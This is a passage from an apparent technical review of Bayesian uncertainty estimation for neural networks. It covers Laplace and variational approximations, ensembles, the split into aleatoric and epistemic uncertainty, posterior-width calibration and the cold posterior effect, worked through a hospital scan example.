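The probability falls because the sigmoid is nearly flat at the top. A variance of 4 means the logit could easily be 2 or 6. At 6 the probability is 0.998, barely higher than 0.982, but at 2 it is only 0.881, so the low values lower the average more than the high ones raise it. Numerical integration gives 0.932, so the approximation is off by less than a percentage point.

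Setting the width of the posterior is a serious problem in its own right, because a wrong variance can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 20 and a check by a doctor a loss of 1, so the system should file an answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.95. If the true frequency of right answers is 0.924, filing has an average loss of 1.52 and the hospital should ask the doctor. A method that made the variance a hundred times too small would report 0.981, and the system would file the answer at a regret of 0.52. If the variance were a hundred times too large on every scan, the system would file an answer only when its logit was above 37, so the doctor would have to read almost all of them.

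Averaging in this way never moves a probability across one half, so with two classes it doesn't change the network's answers or its accuracy. It can change how the answers rank by confidence, because the weight average divides each logit by a number that depends on the scan. Two scans with a logit of 4 can end up with probabilities of 0.981 and 0.924 if the first resembles the training data and the second doesn't. An output temperature would keep their probabilities equal, because it divides every logit by the same number.

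### Three other approximations

Variational inference also usually produces a Gaussian, q(w), but fits it in a separate training run. Training adjusts the means and variances of q to minimise its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior p(w | D), which is the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. The common "mean-field" form treats the weights as independent, so it stores a mean and a variance for each one. Each prediction averages the outputs of several networks whose weights are drawn from q.

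Assuming the weights are independent can make the logit's variance too low or too high. If the two last-layer weights in the example have a covariance of 0.5, the logit's true variance is 6 and the probability is 0.899. The mean-field Gaussian with the lowest divergence has weight variances of 0.5 and 0.67, which give a logit variance of 2.67 and an overconfident probability of 0.942. If the covariance is −0.5, the true variance is only 2 and the probability is 0.952, but the approximation still gives 0.942, which is underconfident.

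Stochastic-gradient sampling doesn't assume any particular shape for the posterior. In its simplest form, each step changes the weights by

w ← w + εg + √(2ε) ξ

where ε is a small step size, g is the slope of the log posterior estimated from a small batch of data, and ξ is fresh random noise. Without the noise, the weights would climb to a peak and stay there. With it, they keep wandering and spend more time where the posterior is higher. The operator saves the network at intervals and averages the saved networks' predictions. A step costs about as much as an ordinary training step, but successive networks are nearly identical, so the run has to last longer. The samples become exact only in the limit of a very long run with a shrinking step size. In a small two-dimensional demonstration by Duffield and colleagues, a single run had trouble getting from one peak to another.

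A deep ensemble is the simplest of the four. Engineers train the same design several times from different random starting weights and average the predictions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) says that the computation needed for training usually limits an ensemble to between five and ten networks. Storage rarely matters on a server, since ten 50-layer ResNets take up about one gigabyte. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) points out that storage can rule out ensembles on small devices with little memory.

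In the table below, d is the number of weights and M the number of networks that the operator keeps.

| Method | Numbers stored | Extra training | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised Laplace | About d² for the full covariance, 2d for the diagonal | One pass for the diagonal, far more for the full matrix | One network plus its Jacobian |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2d | A separate training run | One network per random draw |
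| Stochastic-gradient sampling | M × d | One long run or several parallel ones | M networks |
| Deep ensemble | M × d | M training runs in all | M networks |

Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian. The procedure doesn't ensure that networks appear in proportion to their posterior probability, and Duffield and colleagues observe that they gather at the posterior's peaks. They show that adding suitable noise to each training run turns the ensemble into parallel samplers that converge to the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov reply to this kind of objection that the aim is an accurate value for the integral, which doesn't require samples from the posterior. A few good networks from different regions may give a better average than many samples around one peak. This is a reasonable defence of the ensemble's predictions, but an operator who accepts it can't appeal to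 Bayes' rule to justify them and has to rely on how they perform in tests.

### Confidence far from the data

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks become arbitrarily confident on inputs that are extreme enough.

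The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If you keep scaling up an input, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the input, and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. This happens for almost every starting input if no two classes have logits with identical slopes in any region, which is true of practically every trained network.

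Suppose the two-feature network in the example has no constant terms in its layers. Multiplying its input by 10 then multiplies both features by 10 and raises the logit from 4 to 40. The probability differs from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, although the input looks nothing like a scan. An output temperature of 2 would reduce the logit to 20, but doubling the input would bring it back to 40.

Averaging over the weights limits this confidence. When the features grow tenfold, the logit's standard deviation also grows tenfold, so its variance rises from 4 to 400. The approximate probability is then 0.960 instead of practically 1, and it never exceeds 0.961, however extreme the input becomes. For extreme enough inputs, every plausible network gives one class or the other a probability close to 1, so the average probability of a class is roughly the share of the posterior that favours it. The exact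 share here is 97.7%, because the mean logit is two standard deviations above zero.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove a general limit for two classes, using the same approximation. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, with mean μ and covariance Σ, then the confidence on inputs scaled up without end is at most

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ is the smallest variance that the weights have in any direction. For the example this gives 0.984, a little above the actual ceiling of 0.961.

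A ceiling of 0.96 is still much too high for an input that is nothing like the training data. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers explain that the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance, so the standard deviation never outgrows the mean. They add a variance that is negligible near the training data and grows with the cube of the distance. The confidence then falls towards an even split among the classes, while the mean logits stay the same.

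Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, then tested it on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. The ordinary network's average confidence was 98.9%. Applying an output temperature lowered it only to 97.6%, while last-layer Laplace lowered it to 50.6%, nearly an even split between the two classes. The test favors last-layer Laplace, because they had chosen the prior's variance partly by making the network uncertain on noise images.

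The method failed in one case, handwritten digits with ten classes, which the theorem does not cover. The average confidence on extreme noise stayed at 99.9%. An approximation over all the layers, which requires more computation, reduced it to 55.6%.

The theorems also deal with inputs that most systems never receive. Pixel values have a fixed range, so nobody can scale them up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply to images. Photographs of subjects absent from the training data are a more realistic threat. When Kristiadi and colleagues showed house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, its average confidence was 62.5%. The last-layer method lowered this to 45.9%, but adjusting the output temperature alone lowered it to 54.6%. For ordinary images of unfamiliar subjects, averaging over the weights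 helps, but much less than the results on extreme noise suggest.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The averaged probability doesn't show whether the individual networks agree, so it can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the distinction may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately.

For everyone else, the usual way to separate the two relies on entropy:

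H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

This is the expected log loss of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, measured in bits because the logarithm has base 2. With two classes, it runs from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for an even chance. The split is

H[p(y | x, D)] = E_w H[p(y | x, w)] + I(y; w | x, D)

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which researchers take as the aleatoric part. The last term, which they take as the epistemic part, is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. This is how much we would expect to learn about which weights are right from seeing the true answer. With an ensemble, you can calculate the first two quantities directly and subtract the second from the first to get the third.

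| Two networks' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average is 0.5 in every row, but the networks' predictions are identical in the first row and contradictory in the last. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the split as standard for choosing new training data, deciding when a model should abstain, and detecting inputs unlike the training data.

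Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but deny that the two parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model treats every chance of a tumour from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. All its uncertainty comes from ignorance, yet under the formula 0.72 bits count as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model treats chances of exactly 0 and exactly 1 as equally likely and rules out everything in between, which takes considerable knowledge. They conclude that mutual information measures disagreement between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

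They found similar problems in trained models. The randomness of the labels doesn't depend on how many images a network has seen, so the aleatoric part should stay about the same or approach its true value from below as the training set grows. In three of four cases, it started high and fell instead. Accuracy collapsed when they shrank the images to three pixels by three, but the epistemic part stayed low and nearly constant in most of their tests.

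A small ensemble also has trouble separating the two kinds of uncertainty when its networks are very confident, which is when a cautious hospital needs the separation to work. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few such networks cannot produce uncertainty that is mostly epistemic. Suppose five networks give a scan an average probability of 0.98. They disagree most if four of them give 1 and the fifth gives 0.9, but the aleatoric part is still 0.094 bits out of 0.141, or about two thirds. With fifty networks, 49 could give 1 and one could give 0, which would make all the uncertainty epistemic. The paper proves the limit for two classes and conjectures its form for more. In its experiments, the epistemic share also fell as the networks got larger, to about 20% for the largest, and rose with the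 number of networks. A low epistemic figure from a five-network ensemble is therefore weak evidence that more data wouldn't help.

An alternative splits the variance of each class instead of the entropy:

p̄(1 − p̄) = E_w[p(1 − p)] + Var_w(p)

where p is one network's probability for the class and p̄ is the average over the networks. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version on the grounds that it avoids the violations found in mutual information. It does avoid some of them. For instance, moving a range of plausible probabilities up or down without changing its width alters the mutual information but leaves the variance alone. The central complaint survives, though. For the model that knows nothing, the variance split is 1/4 = 1/6 + 1/12, so two thirds of the uncertainty still counts as aleatoric.

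Others keep using mutual information because it has worked in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives this reason while acknowledging the measure's drawbacks. Bickford Smith and colleagues offer an explanation for this success. In the experiments they review, mutual information was a worse guide than total entropy to how much a model's uncertainty would eventually fall, but choosing new training examples by mutual information produced better models. In simple models where they could calculate everything exactly, mutual information tracked how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters, which is what someone needs to know when choosing the next few examples to label.

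For decisions, Bickford Smith and colleagues propose dropping the two-part scheme and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. The uncertainty that data can remove is then the amount by which the data is expected to reduce that loss. In the earlier hospital example, a mistake has a loss of 100 and a check by the doctor has a loss of 1. If the network's answer for a scan is 98% likely to be right, filing it has an expected loss of 2, so the best action is to ask the doctor. Further training data might show, with equal probability, that the true chance is 100% or 96%. The system could file the answer with no loss in the first case and would still ask the doctor in the second, so the expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.5. If the 2% risk comes from randomness in the scans themselves, the same data would not reduce the loss.

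## Setting the width of the parameter posterior

As the hospital example showed, a parameter posterior that is too narrow or too wide can lead to wrong decisions. Both errors are easy to make, and a test on ordinary data can miss them.

### What fixes the width

For a single weight, the Laplace approximation gives a posterior variance of

1 / (ηNh + λ)

Here N is the number of independent training examples, and h is the average curvature of the log loss on one example. The prior precision λ is one divided by the prior's variance. The likelihood weight η is the power to which the analyst raises the likelihood before combining it with the prior; under Bayes' rule, η is 1. Statisticians often call η the learning rate, but engineers use that name for the step size in training.

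With N = 10,000, h = 1, λ = 0.01 and η = 1, the variance is almost exactly 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The prior hardly matters here, but it often does in a large network. Suppose the hospital adjusts all 25 million weights of a 50-layer ResNet using 1,000 scans, and the network outputs one logit. In the linearised approximation, each scan adds curvature along a single direction in the space of weights. The data therefore add no curvature along at least 24,999,000 directions, where the standard deviation is 1/√λ. The network's output may depend little on those directions for a scan much like the training scans, but can depend on them heavily for an unfamiliar one.

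### Averaging a loss that Bayes' rule sums

Bayes' rule uses the sum of the log loss over all N examples, but training code usually averages it so that the same step size works for datasets of different sizes. This is harmless in ordinary training, because dividing the whole objective by N doesn't move its minimum, but it makes the curvature at the minimum N times smaller.

If an engineer passes the averaged loss to a routine that expects the sum, Nh in the formula becomes h. In the example with N = 10,000, the variance is then 1/1.01 instead of 1/10,000.01, so the standard deviation is about 100 times too large. A logit variance that should be 0.04 becomes nearly 400. For the logit of 4 in the last section, the error lowers the probability from 0.981 to about 0.58.

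Duffield and colleagues recommend keeping the average and dividing both the log prior and the temperature by N. The posterior temperature T widens or narrows the whole posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, and T = 1 is Bayes' rule. With their scaling, the posterior is proportional to

exp{ [average log likelihood + (1/N) log p(w)] / (1/N) }

Dividing by 1/N multiplies everything in the square brackets by N, which restores the sum. Entering a temperature of 1/N in their software therefore gives T = 1, and a user who enters 1 gets T = N.

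Scaling only the temperature creates a different error, because the prior then counts N times. Suppose h and λ are both 1 and the weight that best fits the data is 2. The correct posterior peaks at 1.9998, but leaving the prior unscaled moves the peak to 1.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting is more dangerous than forgetting the 1/N, because it makes the posterior too narrow. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 scans are five nearly identical images of each of 2,000 patients. Using N = 10,000 then makes the variance five times too small and the standard deviation about 2.2 times too small. The error is smaller if a patient's images are only partly alike. For a simple average, with a correlation of 0.5 between those images, the true variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the calculated one, so the calculated standard deviation is about 1.7 times too small. The problem doesn't show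 up during training, so the hospital has to know where its scans came from.

*Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (Syring and Martin, 2015) gives a more severe case. They simulated measurements along a line, with nearby values correlated, and analysed them with a simplified likelihood that treats every pair of measurements as independent. Each measurement belongs to many pairs, so the posterior was far too narrow. To get intervals of the right width, they had to lower η to 0.015, which makes the standard deviation about eight times as large.

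### Where a wrong width does its damage

A regression through the origin predicts y = wx plus noise, and here the noise has variance 1. Suppose there are 100 training points, all with x equal to 1 or −1. Each has a curvature of 1, so with a negligible prior the slope w has a variance of 0.01. The predictive variance at a new input x is

1 + 0.01x²

The 1 is aleatoric variance and the rest is epistemic. Counting every training point ten times would shrink the slope's variance to 0.001.

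| Input x | Correct predictive variance | With the slope variance too small | Coverage of the resulting "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.001 | 94.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 85% |
| 30 | 10 | 1.9 | 61% |

At x = 1 almost all the uncertainty is noise, so a tenfold error in the slope's variance hardly changes the interval. At x = 30 the interval should extend 6.2 on either side of the prediction but extends only 2.7. Counting each point five times instead of ten would still reduce the coverage there to 70%.

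Log loss shows the same pattern. The error raises the expected loss by 0.00002 per case at x = 1 and by 1.3 at x = 30. On a thousand test points like the training data, the total difference would be 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. An operator who expects unfamiliar inputs therefore can't rely on such test points to check the width.

### Choosing the prior precision

The constant p(D) in Bayes' rule, also called the marginal likelihood, is the average probability that networks drawn from the prior give to the training data. It is low if the prior is so narrow that it excludes weights that fit well, or so wide that it includes too many that fit badly. Choosing λ to maximise p(D) balances these two effects and needs no held-out data. For example, if the data give a slope estimate of 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, p(D) is highest when the prior variance is 0.5² − 0.01 = 0.24, so λ =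 1/0.24 ≈ 4.2.

The best value varies a lot between problems. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) lists precisions chosen in this way for eight datasets, ranging from 2.0 for a dataset on the energy use of buildings to 68.1 for CIFAR-10. These correspond to standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.12, so no single default would suit both.

For a network, software has to approximate p(D), usually with the same bell curve that approximates the posterior. This assumes that training reached a peak of the posterior, which is untrue if it stopped early. Antorán Cabiscol found that early stopping, stochastic optimisation and normalisation layers all conflict with choosing the prior in this way. A normalisation layer cancels any overall rescaling of the weights that feed it, so the size of those weights is a poor guide to how wide their prior should be. Without the corrections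 Antorán Cabiscol developed for these problems, the textbook formula may give a poor λ for an ordinary trained network.

In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) compare the marginal likelihood with two alternatives for choosing λ. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, to classify text in four datasets, using between 64 and 4,096 examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to some of a pretrained model's weight matrices. Every method used the same fine-tuned weights and the same Laplace approximation, so any difference in the results came from λ.

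Their own method estimates λ before fine-tuning begins. If the task requires a large change in the weights, the pretrained model's errors should be related across examples that depend on the weights in similar ways. Let rₙ be the label of example n (0 or 1) minus the pretrained model's probability, and let gₙ be the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights. Then for two different examples

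E[rₙ rₘ] ≈ θ gₙ · gₘ

where θ is the prior variance of each entry in the weight change. Suppose the pretrained model gives two positive reviews a probability of 0.6 of being positive. Both errors are 0.4, and their product is 0.16. If gₙ · gₘ is 8, this pair suggests a θ of 0.02. One pair is mostly noise, so the method fits θ to all the pairs by least squares and then converts it to λ. This took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

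The method gave a lower test log loss than the fine-tuned weights alone in all 46 runs. It also beat the marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Choosing λ by log loss on validation data did better still, by 0.03 to 0.09. With 256 or more examples, most of that advantage disappeared when Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used the validation data to fit an output temperature to their method's predictions. With 64 examples, however, the validation set contained only 13, and fitting a temperature made the log loss and calibration error worse for every method.

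The λ chosen on validation data was not the best for every purpose. On the three datasets of positive and negative reviews, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested whether the model was more uncertain about news articles than about reviews. Their estimate of λ separated the two better than the validation choice in 30 of 34 runs, although the validation choice was slightly better on the fourth dataset. This fits the regression example, in which familiar test points are little help in choosing the right width for unfamiliar ones.

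The estimate also works less well for larger adapters. According to the theory, λ should fall with the square root of the rank, the shared dimension of the two thin matrices, so going from rank 4 to rank 64 would divide it by 4. In the experiments, the best λ fell roughly in proportion to the rank, or by a factor of about 16, and the method's log loss got worse as the rank increased. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the linearised predictions, whose variance depends on the rank differently from the prior's.

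Scoring held-out cases jointly can give more information about the width than scoring them one at a time. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, cite a 2025 result by McLatchie and colleagues that the likelihood weight hardly affects predictions once the training sample is large. Scores of individual held-out cases are then little help in choosing the weight. For people who want the posterior to cover the best parameter, Lee and colleagues propose a second score, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to all the held-out outcomes together. Under this score, a single unknown slope has to account for all the outcomes.

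With many held-out points, scoring them jointly amounts to measuring the posterior density at the best-fitting slope. In the regression, making the slope's variance ten times too small worsens the joint score by about 3.3 on average, compared with 0.00002 per case for the ordinary score. But the joint score depends on a single error, the gap between the trained slope and the best one. If training happens to land within 0.01 of the best slope, a standard deviation of 0.01 scores better than one of 0.1, the size of the typical error, so a good score may reflect a lucky training set.

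### Calibrating the likelihood weight

The posterior can have the wrong width even with a good prior and a correct count of the data, because the likelihood may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of the parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models*, give an example in which the data are counts from a geometric distribution with mean 1 and variance 2. The analyst fits a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean. With n observations, the posterior variance of the mean is 1/n, but the variance of the estimate across datasets is 2/n. A 95% interval for the mean therefore contains the best-fitting value in only 83% of datasets. This figure doesn't measure how often prediction intervals contain new outcomes.

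Lowering η to 0.5 would double the posterior variance and correct the interval. In a real problem the analyst doesn't know the true variation between datasets, so Syring and Martin estimate it with the bootstrap, which imitates new datasets by drawing from the original one with replacement.

1. Choose a starting η and draw about 200 resampled datasets.
2. Compute the posterior for each resampled dataset, using the current η, and find its 95% region.
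3. Count the share of regions that contain the estimate from the original data.
4. Add a step size times (share − 0.95) to η, and repeat from the second step with smaller and smaller step sizes until the share is close to 0.95.

In the Poisson example, starting at η = 1 gives a share of about 0.83. With a step size of 1, the first update lowers η to 0.88, still far from 0.5. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes the starting value and the step size as critical for fast convergence.

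Syring and Martin tested the procedure on simulated regressions with 50 observations, in which the noise varied with the inputs although the model assumed it was constant. Ordinary 95% intervals for the three slopes covered the true values 87 to 89% of the time. Calibration, with an average η of 0.80, raised coverage to 93 or 94% and lengthened the intervals by about 17%. Holmes and Walker's rival method, which matches a measure of information, gave an average η of 1.29 and reduced coverage to between 80 and 84%. Wu and Martin's broader comparison, *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), also favours the bootstrap for giving the posterior a meaningful spread in finite samples, though Martin helped to invent the method.

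The likelihood weight η must be set fairly precisely. Wang and colleagues varied it in a misspecified model of a grid whose cells take one of three states. With 150 observations, coverage was 94.8% at the calibrated weight, 99.8% at a quarter of that weight, and 67.8% at four times that weight. They propose an alternative that needs no likelihood weight, but they designed it for discrete models and their theory assumes a fixed number of parameters.

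Bootstrap calibration takes a lot of computing because every resampled dataset needs its own posterior, often at many values of η. Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, timed it on a five-coefficient model of heart disease, using records of 462 people. With 500 resampled datasets, it took 11,028 seconds, or about three hours. Sugasawa's faster version took 12 seconds and gave the same η, 0.25. It gives the observations random weights instead of resampling them, and reweights existing posterior samples instead of drawing new ones. Sugasawa offers a heuristic argument for the method but no formal guarantee of coverage at the η it selects.

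Syring and Martin had analysed the same heart-disease data with the same kind of model and obtained an η of about 0.09, which implies a posterior roughly 1.7 times as wide as Sugasawa's. One likely reason for the difference is that Sugasawa calibrated the average coverage of the separate coefficients, whereas Syring and Martin's method aims to calibrate a joint region for all of them. The method's developers acknowledge in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) that an analyst with a misspecified model has to choose which region to calibrate.

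These studies used regressions and other fairly simple models, and applying their methods to a neural network would be harder. If fine-tuning takes 30 to 40 minutes, as it did for RoBERTa-large, training on 200 resampled datasets would take 100 to 133 hours. Intervals for individual weights also mean little, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the network's outputs. The hospital could instead calibrate intervals for the logits of selected scans. Sugasawa's definition of coverage allows this because it applies to any number computed from the parameters, but the calibration would hold only for scans like the selected ones.

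### Why one number seldom corrects every direction

A single η widens or narrows the posterior by the same factor in every direction that the data determine. Suppose a model has two parameters and the ordinary posterior gives each a variance of 1/n, but the estimate of the first actually has variance 4/n and the estimate of the second has variance 1/n.

| Likelihood weight η | Coverage for the first parameter | Coverage for the second | Average |
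|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 95% | 81% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 99.99% | 97.5% |

An η of 0.35 gives 95% coverage on average but the wrong coverage for both parameters. In Syring and Martin's example with correlated measurements, the calibrated posterior matched the correct one for one parameter and was too wide for the other. Similarly, in *Gibbs posterior inference on multivariate quantiles* (2020), calibration stretched a two-dimensional region until it roughly matched the correct ellipse in its widest direction.

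The same problem arises between groups of cases. Sugasawa simulated groups of 15 observations with different shares of outliers. With 20 groups and one common η, the 95% intervals had 99.3% coverage in the cleanest quarter of groups and 96.2% in the most contaminated. Giving each group its own η reduced coverage in the most contaminated quarter to 91.6%, because 15 observations are too few to estimate η reliably. Pulling the separate values towards the common one brought coverage to between 94.2% and 96.8% in all four quarters.

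The sandwich covariance corrects each direction separately. Its formula is

V = J⁻¹ K J⁻¹ / n

where J is the average curvature of the loss and K is the covariance of the gradients from individual examples. If the model is correct, J and K are equal and V reduces to the usual J⁻¹/n. For the Poisson model with a mean of 1, the curvature is 1 and the gradients have variance 2, so V is 2/n, as it should be. When observations come in clusters, such as several scans of one patient, the analyst adds up the gradients within each cluster before computing K. This also corrects for double counting.

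In *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, Tamano and Tomo (2025) use V to adjust samples from a posterior with the wrong width. For a single weight, they multiply each sample's distance from the centre by the correct standard deviation divided by the posterior's. If the posterior's standard deviation is 0.01 and the sandwich gives 0.022, every distance grows by a factor of 2.2. For several weights, they multiply by a matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. The procedure needs no bootstrap and no search for η.

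A test of the correction used 200 simulated datasets, each with 100 groups of five related observations, and varied η from 0.01 to 100. Without the correction, the coverage of 95% intervals fell from 100% at the smallest η to 10.5% at the largest. With it, coverage stayed between 96.5% and 97.0%.

Those figures refer to an odd target, however. The true slope in the simulation was 2, but the model included a strong penalty that pulled the estimate towards zero, so it would settle at 0.816 even with unlimited data. The corrected intervals covered 0.816 but were only about 0.19 wide, so an interval centred near 0.816 is far from including 2. Tamano and Tomo state this, and it follows from their definition of the target. A prior or penalty that grows with the data can therefore leave an operator with well-calibrated intervals around the wrong number.

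Their theory also requires a fixed number of parameters and an invertible curvature matrix. The ResNet with 25 million weights, trained on 1,000 scans, fails the second condition unless the penalty supplies the missing curvature, and 1,000 gradients provide no information about K in most directions. The correction is more realistic for the last layer alone. In a 50-layer ResNet with one output, that layer has about 2,000 weights, and a hospital with scans from 100,000 different patients could estimate both matrices. The result would still leave out uncertainty about the earlier layers.

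The predictions can still be wrong when the parameter posterior has the right width. In the Poisson example, unlimited data would determine the mean exactly and the parameter posterior would shrink to a point. The model would then predict a count of 4 or more with probability 1.9%, but such counts occur 6.25% of the time. An operator who cares about large counts would have to change the likelihood or correct the predicted probabilities, because no value of λ or η would make this model match the data.

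## When a narrower posterior predicts better than Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule sets the posterior temperature T to 1. But neural networks often predict better when researchers lower T, making the posterior much narrower than the rule prescribes. They call this the cold posterior effect. It is a problem for anyone who wants to justify a network's probabilities by appeal to Bayes' rule. Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is and what causes it.

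### Better predictions at a temperature of 0.0001

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied a 20-layer ResNet that classified CIFAR-10 images and a second network that judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive. They used stochastic-gradient sampling with a step size that repeatedly shrank towards zero, and saved a network whenever the steps were smallest and the simulation most accurate. For the image classifier, they made 1,500 passes through the training data at each temperature and averaged the predictions of 27 saved networks.

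At a temperature of T = 1, the averaged image classifier got 88.2% of the test images right and had a log loss of 0.358. A single network trained in the ordinary way got 92.2% right. Below a temperature of about 0.1, the averaged classifier improved on both measures, and even at 0.0001 it did better than the single network. The best temperature for the film reviews was between 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also reduced the ECE on both tasks.

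A temperature of 0.0001 makes every standard deviation in the Laplace approximation 100 times smaller. This overcounts the evidence, because Bayes' rule would give the same posterior if the training set contained 10,000 copies of every example and the prior were 10,000 times as precise.

Other researchers had already used cold posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier sampling papers that used temperatures of 0.2 or less, two of them because of coding errors. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

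They also checked whether their sampler was at fault. In an accurate simulation, 99% of certain statistics about the weights' motion should fall within a known range, and in theirs, 98.9% did. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, the sampler agreed with a more exact method and T = 1 was best, as it should be. They estimated that even infinitely many samples would reduce the image classifier's log loss at T = 1 only to 0.341. They therefore suspected the prior more than the sampler.

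### A reference posterior from 512 chips

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a much more accurate sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is lower where the posterior is higher. Each new sample takes three steps:

1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Follow its motion for many small steps, computing the slope from the whole training set each time.
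3. Accept or reject the final position, with a probability that corrects for the error of moving in finite steps.

Stochastic-gradient sampling usually skips the third step and estimates the slope from a small batch, so its samples are slightly wrong even after a long run. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids both errors but needs far more computation. On CIFAR-10, each sample required 70,248 small steps and took about an hour on 512 specialised chips. The full experiment produced 720 sampled networks and used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Izmailov and colleagues offer it as a reference for judging less demanding methods, not for practical use.

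The reference isn't perfect, because some individual weights had clearly different distributions in different runs. But for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the values within one run varied nearly as much as the values from several runs pooled together, which suggests that each run had explored the possible predictions well.

At T = 1, the sampled networks together classified 89.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks and 83.4% for a single one. All were less accurate than they could have been because they trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images, without the usual flipped and shifted copies. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log loss were best at T = 1, although colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE.

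These results contradict the claim that Bayesian networks need a cold posterior. The film-review evidence for it looks especially weak. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% they read from the original graph.

### Augmented images

The original code reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10, and Izmailov and colleagues traced it to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. They ran the code with and without augmentation, and with two kinds of normalisation layer.

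| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Log loss at T = 1 | Log loss at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling cuts the log loss by about a quarter with augmentation, but makes both measures worse without it. The sampler was the same throughout, so crude sampling can't explain the difference. In a similar earlier test by Wenzel and colleagues, cooling without augmentation raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points and didn't improve the log loss.

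One possible reason is that augmentation gives the network more evidence than the likelihood counts. A shifted picture of a cat adds some information, but the likelihood averages over the copies and counts them as one picture. Moderate cooling would then be sensible. How much is unclear, because the copies are not independent of the original, as *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) points out. This account may also be incomplete. *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) cites work by Nabarro and colleagues, who designed a valid likelihood for augmented images and found that the effect persisted.

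### Curated labels

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the effect comes from the way people assemble datasets. Suppose three labellers look at each scan, and a hospital keeps only the scans on which all three agree. If each labeller would independently label a scan "tumour" with probability 0.9, all three say "tumour" with probability 0.729 and "healthy" with probability 0.001. Of the scans like this that the hospital keeps, 99.9% are therefore labelled "tumour". The correct likelihood for a kept label involves p³ instead of p, which amounts to a likelihood weight of 3. More labellers would make the weight higher.

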